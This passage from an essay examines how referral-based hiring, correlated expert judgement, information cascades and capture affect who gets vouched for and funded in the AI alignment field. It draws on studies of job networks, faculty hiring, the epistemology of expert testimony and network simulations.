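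The circle's share falls this quickly because the few outsiders who get in are assumed to bring their own friends, and that assumption may be too optimistic. If the founders stay on and keep referring people alongside the newcomers, and every cohort is as large as the founding group, the circle's share of the first three cohorts is 66%, 60% and 56%. Newcomers may also make most of their professional friends at work. If outsiders, once hired, name a member of the circle half the time, the circle's share settles at 61% instead of 36%.

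An echo chamber would also affect hiring through open calls. If distrust of outsiders led the field to give 80% of its advertised posts to the circle, the circle's long-run share would rise to 70%, even if the outsiders it hired referred their own friends as before. A funder who saw 30% of vacancies advertised to all might think the field was opening up.

### Men who could have referred women

The model assumes that people mostly name others like themselves, but they might do so because they don't know anyone else. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2018) tested this for men and women through a recruitment drive in Malawi. A research organisation was hiring survey interviewers and wanted more women. It put up flyers, and 506 men and 310 women came to be tested. Before leaving, each applicant received a letter inviting them to refer one other person for a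 fee. The letter told them to refer a man, a woman, or whichever they liked, with the option chosen at random.

Women made up 38% of those who answered the flyers but only 30% of the people referred by applicants who could choose a man or a woman. Men referred a woman 23% of the time, compared with 43% for women. Yet men who had to refer a woman were as likely to find someone as men who had to refer a man, and the women they referred were about as likely to qualify overall. So the men knew suitable women but thought of men unless they were asked for a woman.

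Giving referrers a stake in how their candidates perform doesn't necessarily widen the group they consider. Linking the referral fee to performance led men in Kolkata to refer fewer relatives, but it didn't lead men in Malawi to refer more women. The Malawian men chose a woman 21% of the time when they earned a bonus for a qualified referral and 23% when they got a fixed fee. When they had to refer a man, the bonus raised the share of referrals who qualified by about 20 percentage points, but it produced no such improvement among the women they referred. Beaman and colleagues suggest that men may have been unable to tell which women were good, or may have found it harder to persuade good women to apply.

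If each group of recruits had referred the next at these rates, women's share would have fallen from 38% to 31% and then levelled off at 29%. The drop is fairly small, but it lasts because more than half of the women named a man, whereas outsiders in the model favour other outsiders.

The referrers in the experiment were themselves applying for the job, so they may not have wanted strong competition. Beaman and colleagues varied how obviously people were competing and found no sign that this mattered, though their estimates were noisy. Gender in Malawi is also very different from membership of a research circle. The finding most likely to apply to research fields is the gap between the people someone could recommend and the people who come to mind. A grantmaker who asks "whom do you know who is good?" may get a narrower list than one who asks for somebody good from outside the usual laboratories.

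### Acquaintances and job moves

Insiders can also miss opportunities when a field is insular. In 1973 Granovetter argued that weak ties are especially useful for finding work. Later studies of large social networks found that people more often followed close contacts into a company than distant ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict him, because close contacts tend to have similar careers and might have ended up at the same company anyway.

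LinkedIn could separate these explanations because it suggests new contacts to its members. Between 2015 and 2019 it ran experiments on more than 20 million people, randomly varying how many of the suggestions were strong or weak ties. Researchers then looked for people who, at least a year after connecting with someone, joined the company where that contact already worked.

The experiments largely supported Granovetter. The likelihood that a new contact led to a job rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, then fell. When tie strength was measured by how often people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties led to more job applications in industries that used a lot of software, while strong ties did so in industries that used little.

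This could be a particular problem for a small field, where long-standing members may share dozens of contacts with most of their colleagues and an outsider shares none, leaving few of the moderately weak ties that seemed to work best. The figure of ten probably doesn't carry over from LinkedIn, where some members have thousands of connections. The experiments recorded only who changed jobs, so they can't show whether employers hired better people.

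### Universities are not an open market either

Critics often compare fields that rely on personal networks with universities, which advertise their posts and demand credentials. Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, examined the careers of 295,089 professors at American universities that award doctorates, from 2011 to 2020. About a fifth of universities (20.4%) had trained 80% of the professors with American doctorates, and five universities had trained 13.8%.

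Only 5% to 23% of professors, depending on the field, worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them. In mathematics and computing, the figure was 13%. Wapman and colleagues defined prestige by hiring, so a department ranks highly if other highly ranked departments hire its graduates. Some hierarchy would appear by chance, because large universities produce more graduates. To allow for this, the researchers randomly rearranged who hired whom while keeping each university's numbers of graduates and hires the same. The real hierarchy was significantly steeper than the randomized ones in 94 of 107 fields.

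Research on faculty hiring describes a core of prestigious universities that exchange professors with each other and send many more to other universities, but rarely hire from them. Professors who trained at the universities that produced the fewest faculty were also nearly twice as likely to leave academia in any given year, which increased the concentration after hiring.

These figures would look the same if the best students went to the best universities and learned more there. Wapman and colleagues say they can't identify the causes, so their study is much better evidence of concentration than of insularity. They also mention earlier research in which authors from prestigious institutions had more papers accepted when reviewers could see their names than when they couldn't. That comparison is closer to the test with two equally able candidates, because showing the names doesn't change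 the quality of the papers.

A field outside the universities may be more open to newcomers than they are, or less. A young researcher with an undistinguished degree might have a better chance with a small nonprofit that knows her work than with a computer science department that doesn't. But a new field that recruits mainly from friends who met at a few elite universities would draw mostly on people those universities had already selected, and among them only on those who knew the right people.

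### How alignment grew outside the universities

Alignment developed largely outside academia. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier stage of the field, up to the aftermath of the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded much of the field. They argue that several overlapping communities had merged into one, whose members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future; and the study of risks to human survival.

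Ahmed and colleagues examined four areas in which this community formed: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence* (a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), follows the forums and decides on a career. By the time she applies for a job at an AI company, she has spent years among people who share her concerns. In their account, the activities that recruit people and those that produce knowledge reinforce each other.

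This explains how membership could come before employment, but it doesn't measure insularity. Anyone can post on a forum or enter a prize competition, and a shy student without contacts might find either much easier than approaching a professor. Measuring insularity would also require counting the people who tried to get in and failed. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering the field as their most complicated career change, but the difficulty of the subject may explain part of that.

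The field gained a good deal by leaving the universities, according to Transformer. It could work much faster. Researchers often shared their work for free and discussed it online within days, whereas even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, said Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Researchers could also choose questions that most academics regarded as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal.

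Safety researchers who published outside the usual academic venues gave up scrutiny from people who didn't share their assumptions, along with some of the trust the public places in academic science. They also lost touch with related research. Specialists in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language) complained that newcomers to interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) kept reinventing existing methods. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said that they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Others, in a sign of insularity, said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

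Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a small team, explained in the essay why this happens. He can just message an applicant he knows, but when a stranger applies, he thinks, "Well, now I have to vet you." Vetting takes time, which a team of a few people has little of, and he didn't say that strangers are worse.

The Alignment Forum, a selective website for technical discussion, shows how a field can depend on trust and still let strangers in. To become a member, a person must have gained "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. But a newcomer can earn that trust by posting good work on LessWrong, a related forum that anyone can join. This is more open than vouching by private phone call, though it favours people who have spare time and like the forum's style.

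Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the field that the essay criticises, so the criticism at least does not flatter the funder. However, the essay's evidence is mostly interviews and examples. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure the lack of outside checking. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true proportion that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. A new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, and Navaie had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, which might have cited just as few checks.

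*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts the complaint that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and related movements shut out other voices, but says that the field has since broadened to include work on governance and on the safety of whole systems. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was now a very hot topic among computer science students. More applicants widen the pool, but as the model shows, this affects only the posts that the field fills openly.

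### Safety and ethics as separate networks

Co-authorship gives a more systematic picture of who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI safety and AI ethics. They associate AI safety with deception, loss of control and threats to human survival, while AI ethics deals more with present harms such as biased algorithms. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords on safety or ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

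Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and labelled authors by tallying their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. If two groups of roughly equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%. They also found that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were linked by five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

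The division seems real, but the figures exaggerate it. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper counts towards both their labels, so co-authors tend to match even if they chose each other for unrelated reasons. Also, 51% of authors with more than one paper matched keywords from both lists, so the two communities don't seem to be closed to each other.

Roytburg and Miller emphasise how few people connect safety and ethics research. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two groups. The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the ordinary shape of co-authorship networks, in which a few prolific people have many co-authors. Two ethics authors were less likely to be connected within five steps (15.0%) than an ethics author and a safety author. Two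 safety authors were the most likely to be connected, at 23.6%.

The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research first appears, so it may miss the most inward-looking part of the field. Even complete co-authorship data would show only whom people work with after they enter the field. A safety researcher who never writes with an ethicist may have turned one down, or may never have met one interested in the same problem.

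### The case for shelter

Some separation may be necessary. Saphra compared academics' wariness of alignment to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Reviewers who think a question is silly will reject good and bad answers alike, so their verdicts carry little information about quality. The NIH reviewer who thought only neurotoxicology was interesting would have been no use to a new field either. If alignment researchers had waited for approval from such people, the field might not exist.

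But a field should need less protection from outsiders as hostility to it declines. When hardly any department would take a student to work on alignment, a private network was perhaps the only place to learn. Now that many students want to work on it, outside reviewers are more likely to object to the methods than to the whole subject, and a field ought to let outsiders criticise its methods.

Employers also have a reason to care about candidates' aims, which a stranger can easily misstate. In *casebash's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, casebash discusses three people who left an organisation that had received safety funding and used what they had learned there in work that speeds up AI. casebash argues that such cases damage trust and make it harder for the organisation to find funding, so employers should be more careful about whom they hire. A friend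 of several years might have some idea of what a candidate plans to do in two years' time, which a test of programming skill won't reveal.

This is a fair point, but the example doesn't show that acquaintance solves the problem. The organisation had already hired all three, so whatever checks it made failed to predict what they would do. Screening for shared aims can also turn into screening for shared opinions. A candidate may badly want AI to go well but think the field's most popular research programme is a waste of money. She is probably one of the people the field most needs to hear from. Asking candidates to care about safety doesn't create an echo chamber by Nguyen's definition, but treating disagreement about research as evidence of bad faith would be a large step towards one.

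Philosophers also disagree about whether a closed group can ever be good for its members' thinking. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble (2023)* argues, against those who defend some bubbles, that all bubbles and echo chambers are intrinsically bad for knowledge, so people in one should try to get out. Even if that is right, a young field might accept the damage for a few years to survive. It would then have to acknowledge the damage, and could not treat its isolation as a sign of good judgement.

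### Evidence that would separate shelter from exclusion

Shelter and exclusion both produce a field full of people who know each other, so counting friendships won't distinguish them. A better test would be to give the same anonymous papers to insiders and competent outsiders, then repeat the experiments to see which results hold up. If the papers that outsiders marked down proved sound, the field would have had good reason to avoid their judgement, but if those papers proved wrong, the field would have been sheltering mistakes.

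An employer could score work tests without names and compare the results with the list of people it would have hired by referral. If outsiders did much better on the anonymous list, they would previously have lost out because they lacked contacts. The employer could later compare the work of the outsiders and insiders it had only narrowly decided to hire. If the outsiders did better work, it had been holding them to a higher standard.

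Employers could also test the concern about aims by recording how many referred staff, and how many staff hired through open calls, later left for work the employer considers harmful. A clearly lower rate among referred staff would support relying on acquaintances, but such departures are rare enough that several organisations would have to pool their records.

The easiest evidence to collect would be how each applicant heard about the job and why the employer rejected those it did. If a laboratory were in a bubble, few strangers would have applied, and it would have judged those few on their work. If the recorded reasons for rejection were often about where applicants came from or whom they associated with, more advertising would not help much.

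## Correlated blind spots: why many endorsements can count as few

A field that recruits through its members' friends ends up with judges who learned from the same people and read the same papers. They will tend to make the same mistakes, which are called correlated blind spots. If a grantmaker calls five of these judges about an applicant and all five recommend funding her, the last four calls may have added very little information.

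### What a second opinion adds

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked when a second expert's agreement with the first should make a layperson more confident in a claim. He answered that agreement should do so only if the second expert is less likely to agree when the first is wrong than when the first is right.

Goldman's plainest example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from his followers, however many there are.

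A second expert can disagree with the first often and still add nothing. In the earlier example, the strict voucher's endorsement raised a candidate's chance of being excellent from 10% to 31%. Suppose a second voucher also endorses the candidate.

| How the second voucher decides | Says yes if the candidate is excellent | Says yes if not | Chance of excellence after both say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
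| Always follows the first | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Follows the first four times in five, at random | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Tosses a coin, then either follows the first or judges for herself | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Always judges for herself, as strictly as the first | 80% | 20% | 64% |

The endorsement of the voucher in the second row adds no information for anyone who has already heard her colleague's. She turns down one in five of the people he likes, which might look like independence, but she turns down excellent and mediocre candidates equally often.

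Goldman describes two ways for a second expert to pass his test. She can reach her view by a separate route, for instance by working with the candidate in another laboratory. Or she can listen to the first expert's reasons, look hard for objections and find none that holds up. So a voucher who has read a colleague's letter can still pass, as long as it might have failed to convince her.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we treat experts as independent unless we have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same subject have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. This shared influence is hard to avoid in a field with twenty competent judges.

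### Dependent people who use their judgement

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objected in 2013 that someone who depends on another person's opinion may still have used judgement in accepting it. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad might check the answer first, or at least satisfy himself that Beth is good at logic. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and thinks that Chad's agreement then supports the answer. If he copied blindly, his agreement would add nothing, but she argues that this is because blind copying isn't rational, so no special rule against dependent opinions is needed.

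Barnett replies that the value of Chad's agreement depends on whether we could have predicted his answer from Beth's. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad catches half her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. When he agrees with her, the odds that she is right double from 5:1 to 10:1, so her chance of being right rises from 83% to 91%. If Chad checks her answers but never changes anything, his agreement adds nothing, however conscientious he feels.

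The case where Chad checks only Beth's general ability is the closest to vouching. We learn from him only that he thinks well of Beth, which we would have learned even if he had missed the exam. Likewise, a voucher who says "I haven't met him, but Alice rates him and I trust Alice" has endorsed Alice. This is useful to a grantmaker who doesn't know Alice, but it tells one who has relied on her for years almost nothing new.

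Lackey is right that a borrowed opinion can carry information, but Goldman's test already allows for this. Good judgement doesn't guarantee independence. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of chickens by their strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. One person, Dawn, uses head movements instead, which also works 90% of the time. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, the evidence on each side is equally strong. The millions all go wrong on the same chickens, even though none of them copied anybody and each may have discovered the method alone.

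Coady, in *When experts disagree*, also rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and thinks Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A listener often can't tell how the second expert reached her view. If a grantmaker thinks the second voucher is equally likely to have copied the first or judged independently, the third row of the table applies, and the grantmaker should raise her estimate to 40%. Counting the second endorsement in full would be a bigger mistake than ignoring it.

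### How many independent judges ten vouchers make

Most vouchers in a small field are only partly independent of each other. A formula gives the combined value of their endorsements. Suppose that *n* equally good judges each estimate the value of a research plan. Each estimate's error has variance *v* (its average squared size), and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

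1. The grantmaker averages the estimates. The variance of the average's error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*².
2. There are *n* variances of *v* each, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rv* each.
3. The variance of the average's error is therefore *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.
4. With *m* independent judges it would be *v*/*m*. The two are equal when *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

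The number *m* is the effective number of independent judges. Ten vouchers (*n* = 10) whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.3 count as 2.7 independent judges. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so no number of such vouchers can count as more than about 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) described such upper bounds as "remarkably low".

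| Vouchers asked | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second phone call adds about half an independent judge, and the tenth adds about a twentieth of one.

Real experts can make very similar judgments. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study of 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. They all had the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If the *Time* forecasters' errors were as correlated as their forecasts, the 13 people would count as 1.6 independent forecasters. But accurate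 forecasters also agree because they are right, and the formula concerns only shared errors, so the true figure could be much higher.

Broomell and Budescu attribute much of the agreement among experts to the evidence itself. In their model, two experts who weigh the evidence quite differently will still agree if the pieces of evidence tend to point the same way. For example, one judge may care most about an applicant's degree, another about her papers and a third about her talks. If the degree, papers and talks all owe a lot to the same famous supervisor, the judges will probably reach the same conclusion.

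Correlation also affects whom a grantmaker should ask next. Broomell and Budescu report that Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that an expert who lowers a group's average correlation can be more useful than the most accurate expert available. Suppose a grantmaker has asked one judge, whose error has a variance of 1. If she adds an equally good judge whose errors correlate with the first one's at 0.6, the error variance of their average falls to 0.80. If she instead adds a judge whose errors are typically 20% larger but unrelated to the first one's, it falls to 0.61, so the slightly less accurate judge is the better second choice.

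This shouldn't be taken too literally, because a grantmaker would have to guess *r*, and averages work badly when a few errors are enormous. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found such errors when he compared expert panels' estimates with the true values. Dependence between experts made the panels worse by one measure of performance and better by another. But he also found that agreement among the experts didn't predict how well a panel would do, which suggests that a grantmaker shouldn't take much comfort from hearing the same opinion in five phone calls.

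### How a cascade forms

People's judgments can also become dependent simply because they watch each other. Suppose several funders decide in turn whether to back a new research programme, which is as likely to be good as bad. Each has a private impression that is right two times in three. Each can see the earlier funders' decisions but not their impressions. A funder who finds the evidence tied goes with her own impression.

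1. The first funder has nothing else to go on, so she follows her impression.
2. The second funder can work out the first one's impression from her decision. If his own matches it, he decides the same way. If it doesn't, the evidence is tied and he follows his own.
3. If the first two disagree, their impressions cancel out and the third funder has to start again from nothing.
4. If the first two agree, the third funder joins them even if her own impression points the other way, because it is outnumbered two to one. Her decision therefore reveals nothing about her impression. The fourth funder has no more to go on than she had and does the same, as does everyone after him.

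This is an information cascade, which the 2021 review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* defines as a person taking the same action regardless of their private signal.

The first two funders are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two start from scratch. When a pair agrees, it is wrong one time in five, and the rest of the group then follows it to the wrong answer. Fifty funders may end up backing the programme, but their support is worth only as much as two independent impressions, because the other 48 added no information.

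The funders had plenty of information between them. If eleven of them had written down their impressions before anyone decided, and then gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 12% of the time. With 101 funders, the majority would hardly ever have been wrong. The third funder was right to ignore her impression if she wanted the best chance of a good decision, but doing so left later funders with less to learn from.

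In some models, the next person always has a small chance of forming an impression strong enough to go against the crowd. But *Information Cascades and Social Learning* reports that this chance can shrink so quickly that everybody still ends up making the same choice, often the wrong one. In that case, learning never stops completely, but it becomes arbitrarily slow.

Good evidence can easily break a cascade. The fifty funders' combined support amounts to odds of 4 to 1, so an unfavorable result from a test that is right nine times in ten should outweigh it. But in a field with slow feedback, such a test may not exist for years.

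### One opinion counted several times

The funders in a cascade know they are following other people, but people can also lose track of where an opinion came from. For example, Ana has worked with an applicant and tells Ben and Cleo that he is excellent. A grantmaker later asks all three, and Ben and Cleo, who have never met him, repeat what she said. If Ana is as strict as the strict voucher, the applicant has a 31% chance of being excellent, but a grantmaker who treats the three endorsements as independent will estimate 88%.

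Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel studied this mistake in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (2003). In their model, people repeatedly share and revise their opinions, but they treat everything they hear as new information, even when it repeats an opinion they have already heard. The group still reaches a consensus, but each person's influence on it depends on how well connected they are as well as how much they know.

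An example with ten equally well-informed people shows how large the effect can be. One of them talks to all the others, who talk only to her. Everyone repeatedly averages the opinions they hear with their own, giving each the same weight. When they finally agree, her original opinion makes up 36% of the consensus and each of the others' makes up 7%, although a fair average would give everybody 10%. She gains this extra weight without pressuring anyone, because the other nine repeat her own view back to her, slightly altered, and she takes it as confirmation.

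DeMarzo and his colleagues also found that people's opinions on many separate issues tend to line up along a single dimension, so anyone who knows a person's view on one issue can guess the rest. A grantmaker who calls one person from each side of such a field has sampled only two opinions, though she may feel she has been thorough.

To correct for repetition, people would need to know who had talked to whom and what they had said, which is practically impossible after a few rounds of gossip. A grantmaker can still ask people who vouch for a researcher how they know what they claim. "I shared an office with her" should count for much more than "everybody says so". Asking would not remove the politeness that Burt found among bankers, which distorts what people choose to pass on.

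### Too much communication among scientists

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that a group can go wrong even when its members share their evidence as well as their conclusions, so sharing evidence may not solve either problem.

Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. In each round, they use whichever method looks better to them, then correctly update their beliefs using all their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Early bad luck can still mislead them. If the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%, the new one will succeed in four or fewer of its first ten trials about a quarter of the time. When everybody sees everybody's results, a bad start can lead them all to abandon the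 new method, and then nobody produces the evidence that could change their minds.

In Zollman's simulations, scientists arranged in a ring, each seeing only two neighbours' results, took longer to agree than scientists who saw everyone's results, but they were more often right. Some of them hadn't seen the discouraging results and kept testing the new method long enough for its advantage to show. Zollman later suggested research on stomach ulcers as a possible real example. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

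Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They reran the simulations with more varied settings and found that fewer connections helped only in a narrow range of cases, where learning was especially hard. The group had to be small, each scientist had to run few trials, and the two methods had to be almost equally good. Otherwise, scientists with more connections were about as reliable as those with fewer, and they reached the right answer sooner.

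Their reply is a good reason not to tell scientists in general to talk less. But Zollman's effect does occur in a narrow range of conditions, and a small field with slow, ambiguous results seems to resemble them. One difference is that his scientists learn after every trial whether the method worked, while many alignment researchers lack that feedback. A field probably doesn't need to restrict communication to get the benefit, because the ring was protected by having somebody who carried on with the unpopular method. Zollman found that well-connected scientists also did well if they started with strong, differing opinions and so took longer to give up. A funder could get some of the same effect by paying two or three people to continue with an approach that most of the field has dropped.

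### Where only experts can recognise experts

Outside evidence can correct a shared mistake if it exists and people can recognise it. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, considers subjects where people can't recognise such evidence. Some subjects have tests that anybody can read. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic got the car to start. Other subjects lack such tests but are linked to subjects that have them. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work.

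Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if it has neither an outside test nor a link to a field with one. On an island, only experts can tell who the experts are. His most likely examples are morality and the appreciation of art, but he also cites the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks much of academic life comes close to being one. A university dean can't judge a candidate outside their own subject and has to rely on the department's judgment.

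Nguyen concludes that expert advice can still help on an island, because someone with fairly sound judgement can pick advisers who will improve it. But advisers can't correct badly flawed judgement, because the person will use that same judgement to choose them. They will then confirm her mistakes, which makes her more confident when she chooses the next adviser. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Unlike the echo chambers in his other work, it doesn't require anyone to distrust outsiders or avoid uncomfortable facts, so he writes that people can be trapped "despite our best efforts".

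A grantmaker who chooses advisers by how often they agree with her will always favour a copy of herself over somebody better. If she tests candidates on ten yes-or-no questions and is wrong about six of them, an adviser who gets everything right will agree with her only four times, while one who gives all the same answers as her will agree ten times. Even if she is wrong about only two, the perfect adviser will agree eight times and the copy will still agree ten times.

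### Which parts of alignment have outside tests

Nguyen accepts that there may be no perfect islands and uses "cognitive swamps" for subjects that are merely very hard for outsiders to check. Outsiders can check some work in AI alignment, but a fair amount of it fits this description.

Some results in alignment research can be checked directly, including attempts to break a model's safeguards. If a company says its model won't explain how to make a nerve agent, and an attacker gets it to do so, a chemist who knows nothing about alignment can confirm that the recipe would work. Researchers can also train a hidden flaw into a model and see whether another team's method finds it. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but deciding whether the theorem applies to real AI systems still takes an expert.

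Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions that researchers use to score models) are harder to classify, because anybody can read the score but it may not measure what the benchmark's name suggests. In *Studying People to Study AI*, an industry researcher complained about an "obsession with a single metric" and said that people make up an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and then align around it. A shared benchmark can thus give a whole field the same blind spot while researchers take reassurance from its rising scores.

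Other questions have no outside test yet, such as whether a method that works on current models will also work on far more capable ones, or which of two research programmes will matter more in ten years. Goldman notes that a question only experts can answer now can become one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but on the day, anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Researchers could therefore write down predictions now and let outsiders score them later. For the worst outcomes in alignment, though, the answer might come too late to use.

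A grantmaker can check praise for a candidate's skill at breaking safeguards against what she has broken. But if ten people say that her research programme is the most promising in the field, their agreement may be the only evidence, and they may all have learned what "promising" means from the same few people. Skill at finding flaws in today's models may have little to do with choosing what to study next, so a good record on testable questions may not be a reason to trust someone on untestable ones.

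### Grantmakers without political experience

People who campaign for AI laws have complained that most of the grantmakers who judge their proposals come from research and have little experience in politics. They say these grantmakers favour research because they understand it and know the people who do it, and can't tell a good lobbyist from a bad one. If so, consulting more people with the same background would help little. For example, if researchers' errors about political proposals correlate at 0.6, five researchers count as 1.47 independent judges, and six count as 1.50.

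Funders do consult people with political experience, and some have begun to hire them. This helps less if funders consult their own friends, who may have picked up much the same views. Preferring research to advocacy could also be correct, because campaigners need to know what to campaign for and there may have been few advocacy proposals worth funding. Many of the critics also want more money for advocacy, including their own, which may bias them but doesn't make them wrong.

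It is also unclear how much political experience improves judgement. Experience teaches best when people find out how their decisions turned out, and feedback in policy work is weak and slow. Outsiders can see some results, such as whether a bill passed or a senator agreed to sponsor it, but the reasons for those results are harder to see. A funder who can't judge political skill may also hire the veteran who sounds most like a researcher.

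The complaint is plausible but unproven. A funder could test it fairly cheaply by asking several people with long political careers and no ties to the field to rank thirty old proposals, without telling them which ones it had funded. If their rankings resembled the grantmakers', the grantmakers' lack of political experience would seem to do little harm. If the veterans agreed with each other but not with the grantmakers, one of the two groups would probably have a blind spot. The funder would still have to work out which, perhaps by looking at what became of the proposals.

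### Neglect of research on people

The second allegation is that the field seldom studies people, although it is meant to protect them from AI. *Studying People to Study AI* is based on a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17 of them. It describes research with human subjects as rare compared with automated benchmarks and simulations in which language models stand in for people.

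Neglect of this kind has already misled researchers in a neighbouring field, explainable AI. They built tools to show users how a model had reached its answer, assuming this would help people work with it. When others tested the tools on people, they found that explanations could make users rely on the model too much and make worse decisions. Researchers who shared the assumption could all have sincerely vouched for one another's tools without discovering the mistake, which was revealed only by testing with users.

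The survey provides some evidence of a bias. Technical researchers valued human studies less than researchers who work on AI's social effects did, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. One interviewee's mentors opposed working with human subjects. Another interviewee wanted to be accepted as a theorist and feared colleagues would dismiss human studies as "woman" research.

But the respondents mostly blamed practical obstacles. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3 as barriers to human research, but doubts about its usefulness or robustness at only 1.2. Technical researchers rated those doubts no higher than social researchers did. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost about $300,000, and another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Across disciplines, people said they would value doing more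 human research than they currently did.

Some of the reluctance is reasonable too. Interviewees criticised existing experiments as badly controlled, and a company may update its model before a slow study of it is finished. Human research has also increased recently, including large experiments on emotional reliance on AI and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

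The survey may overstate the field's interest in human research, because its organisers recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference and people with no interest in the subject had little reason to reply. Still, most respondents saw the gap and could explain it, so the neglect seems to come more from a shortage of time and money than from a shared blind spot.

Vouching could still keep a research gap open. A student who wants to study how forty patients use a chatbot needs someone to tell a funder that she can do it well. If her supervisor and all his friends build benchmarks, she may find nobody who can vouch for her, even though they would all agree that someone should do the study.

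## Capture: when endorsements follow an interest

The supervisor and his friends may simply not know anyone who could vouch for such a student. But suppose the results from her forty patients could show that the benchmark he is famous for measures nothing useful. He would then have a motive to call her plan weak, and he might come to believe it was weak without noticing that motive.

Capture means that endorsements follow the interests of a funder, a company or an established group instead of merit. The test is whether an endorsement would change if the interest changed but the merit stayed the same. For example, a supervisor who praises a research plan that uses their own benchmark might not praise the same plan if the benchmark belonged to a rival.

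In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues collected trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the trials funded by a manufacturer, the overall result favoured that manufacturer's drug. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine and quetiapine beat olanzapine, depending on which company funded the trial. A sponsor can produce this pattern without lying, by choosing a dose or an outcome measure that suits its product.

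An honest mistake is the same whichever interest is at stake, so someone who underrates human studies will do so no matter whose benchmark is at risk. A favour to a friend depends on the relationship, so a Spanish examiner who promoted a former student would probably have done so whatever the student worked on. A captured voucher, by contrast, may praise a stranger or turn down a friend if that serves the interest. Bribery requires a deal, but a captured voucher may have received no offer and may believe every word of the endorsement.

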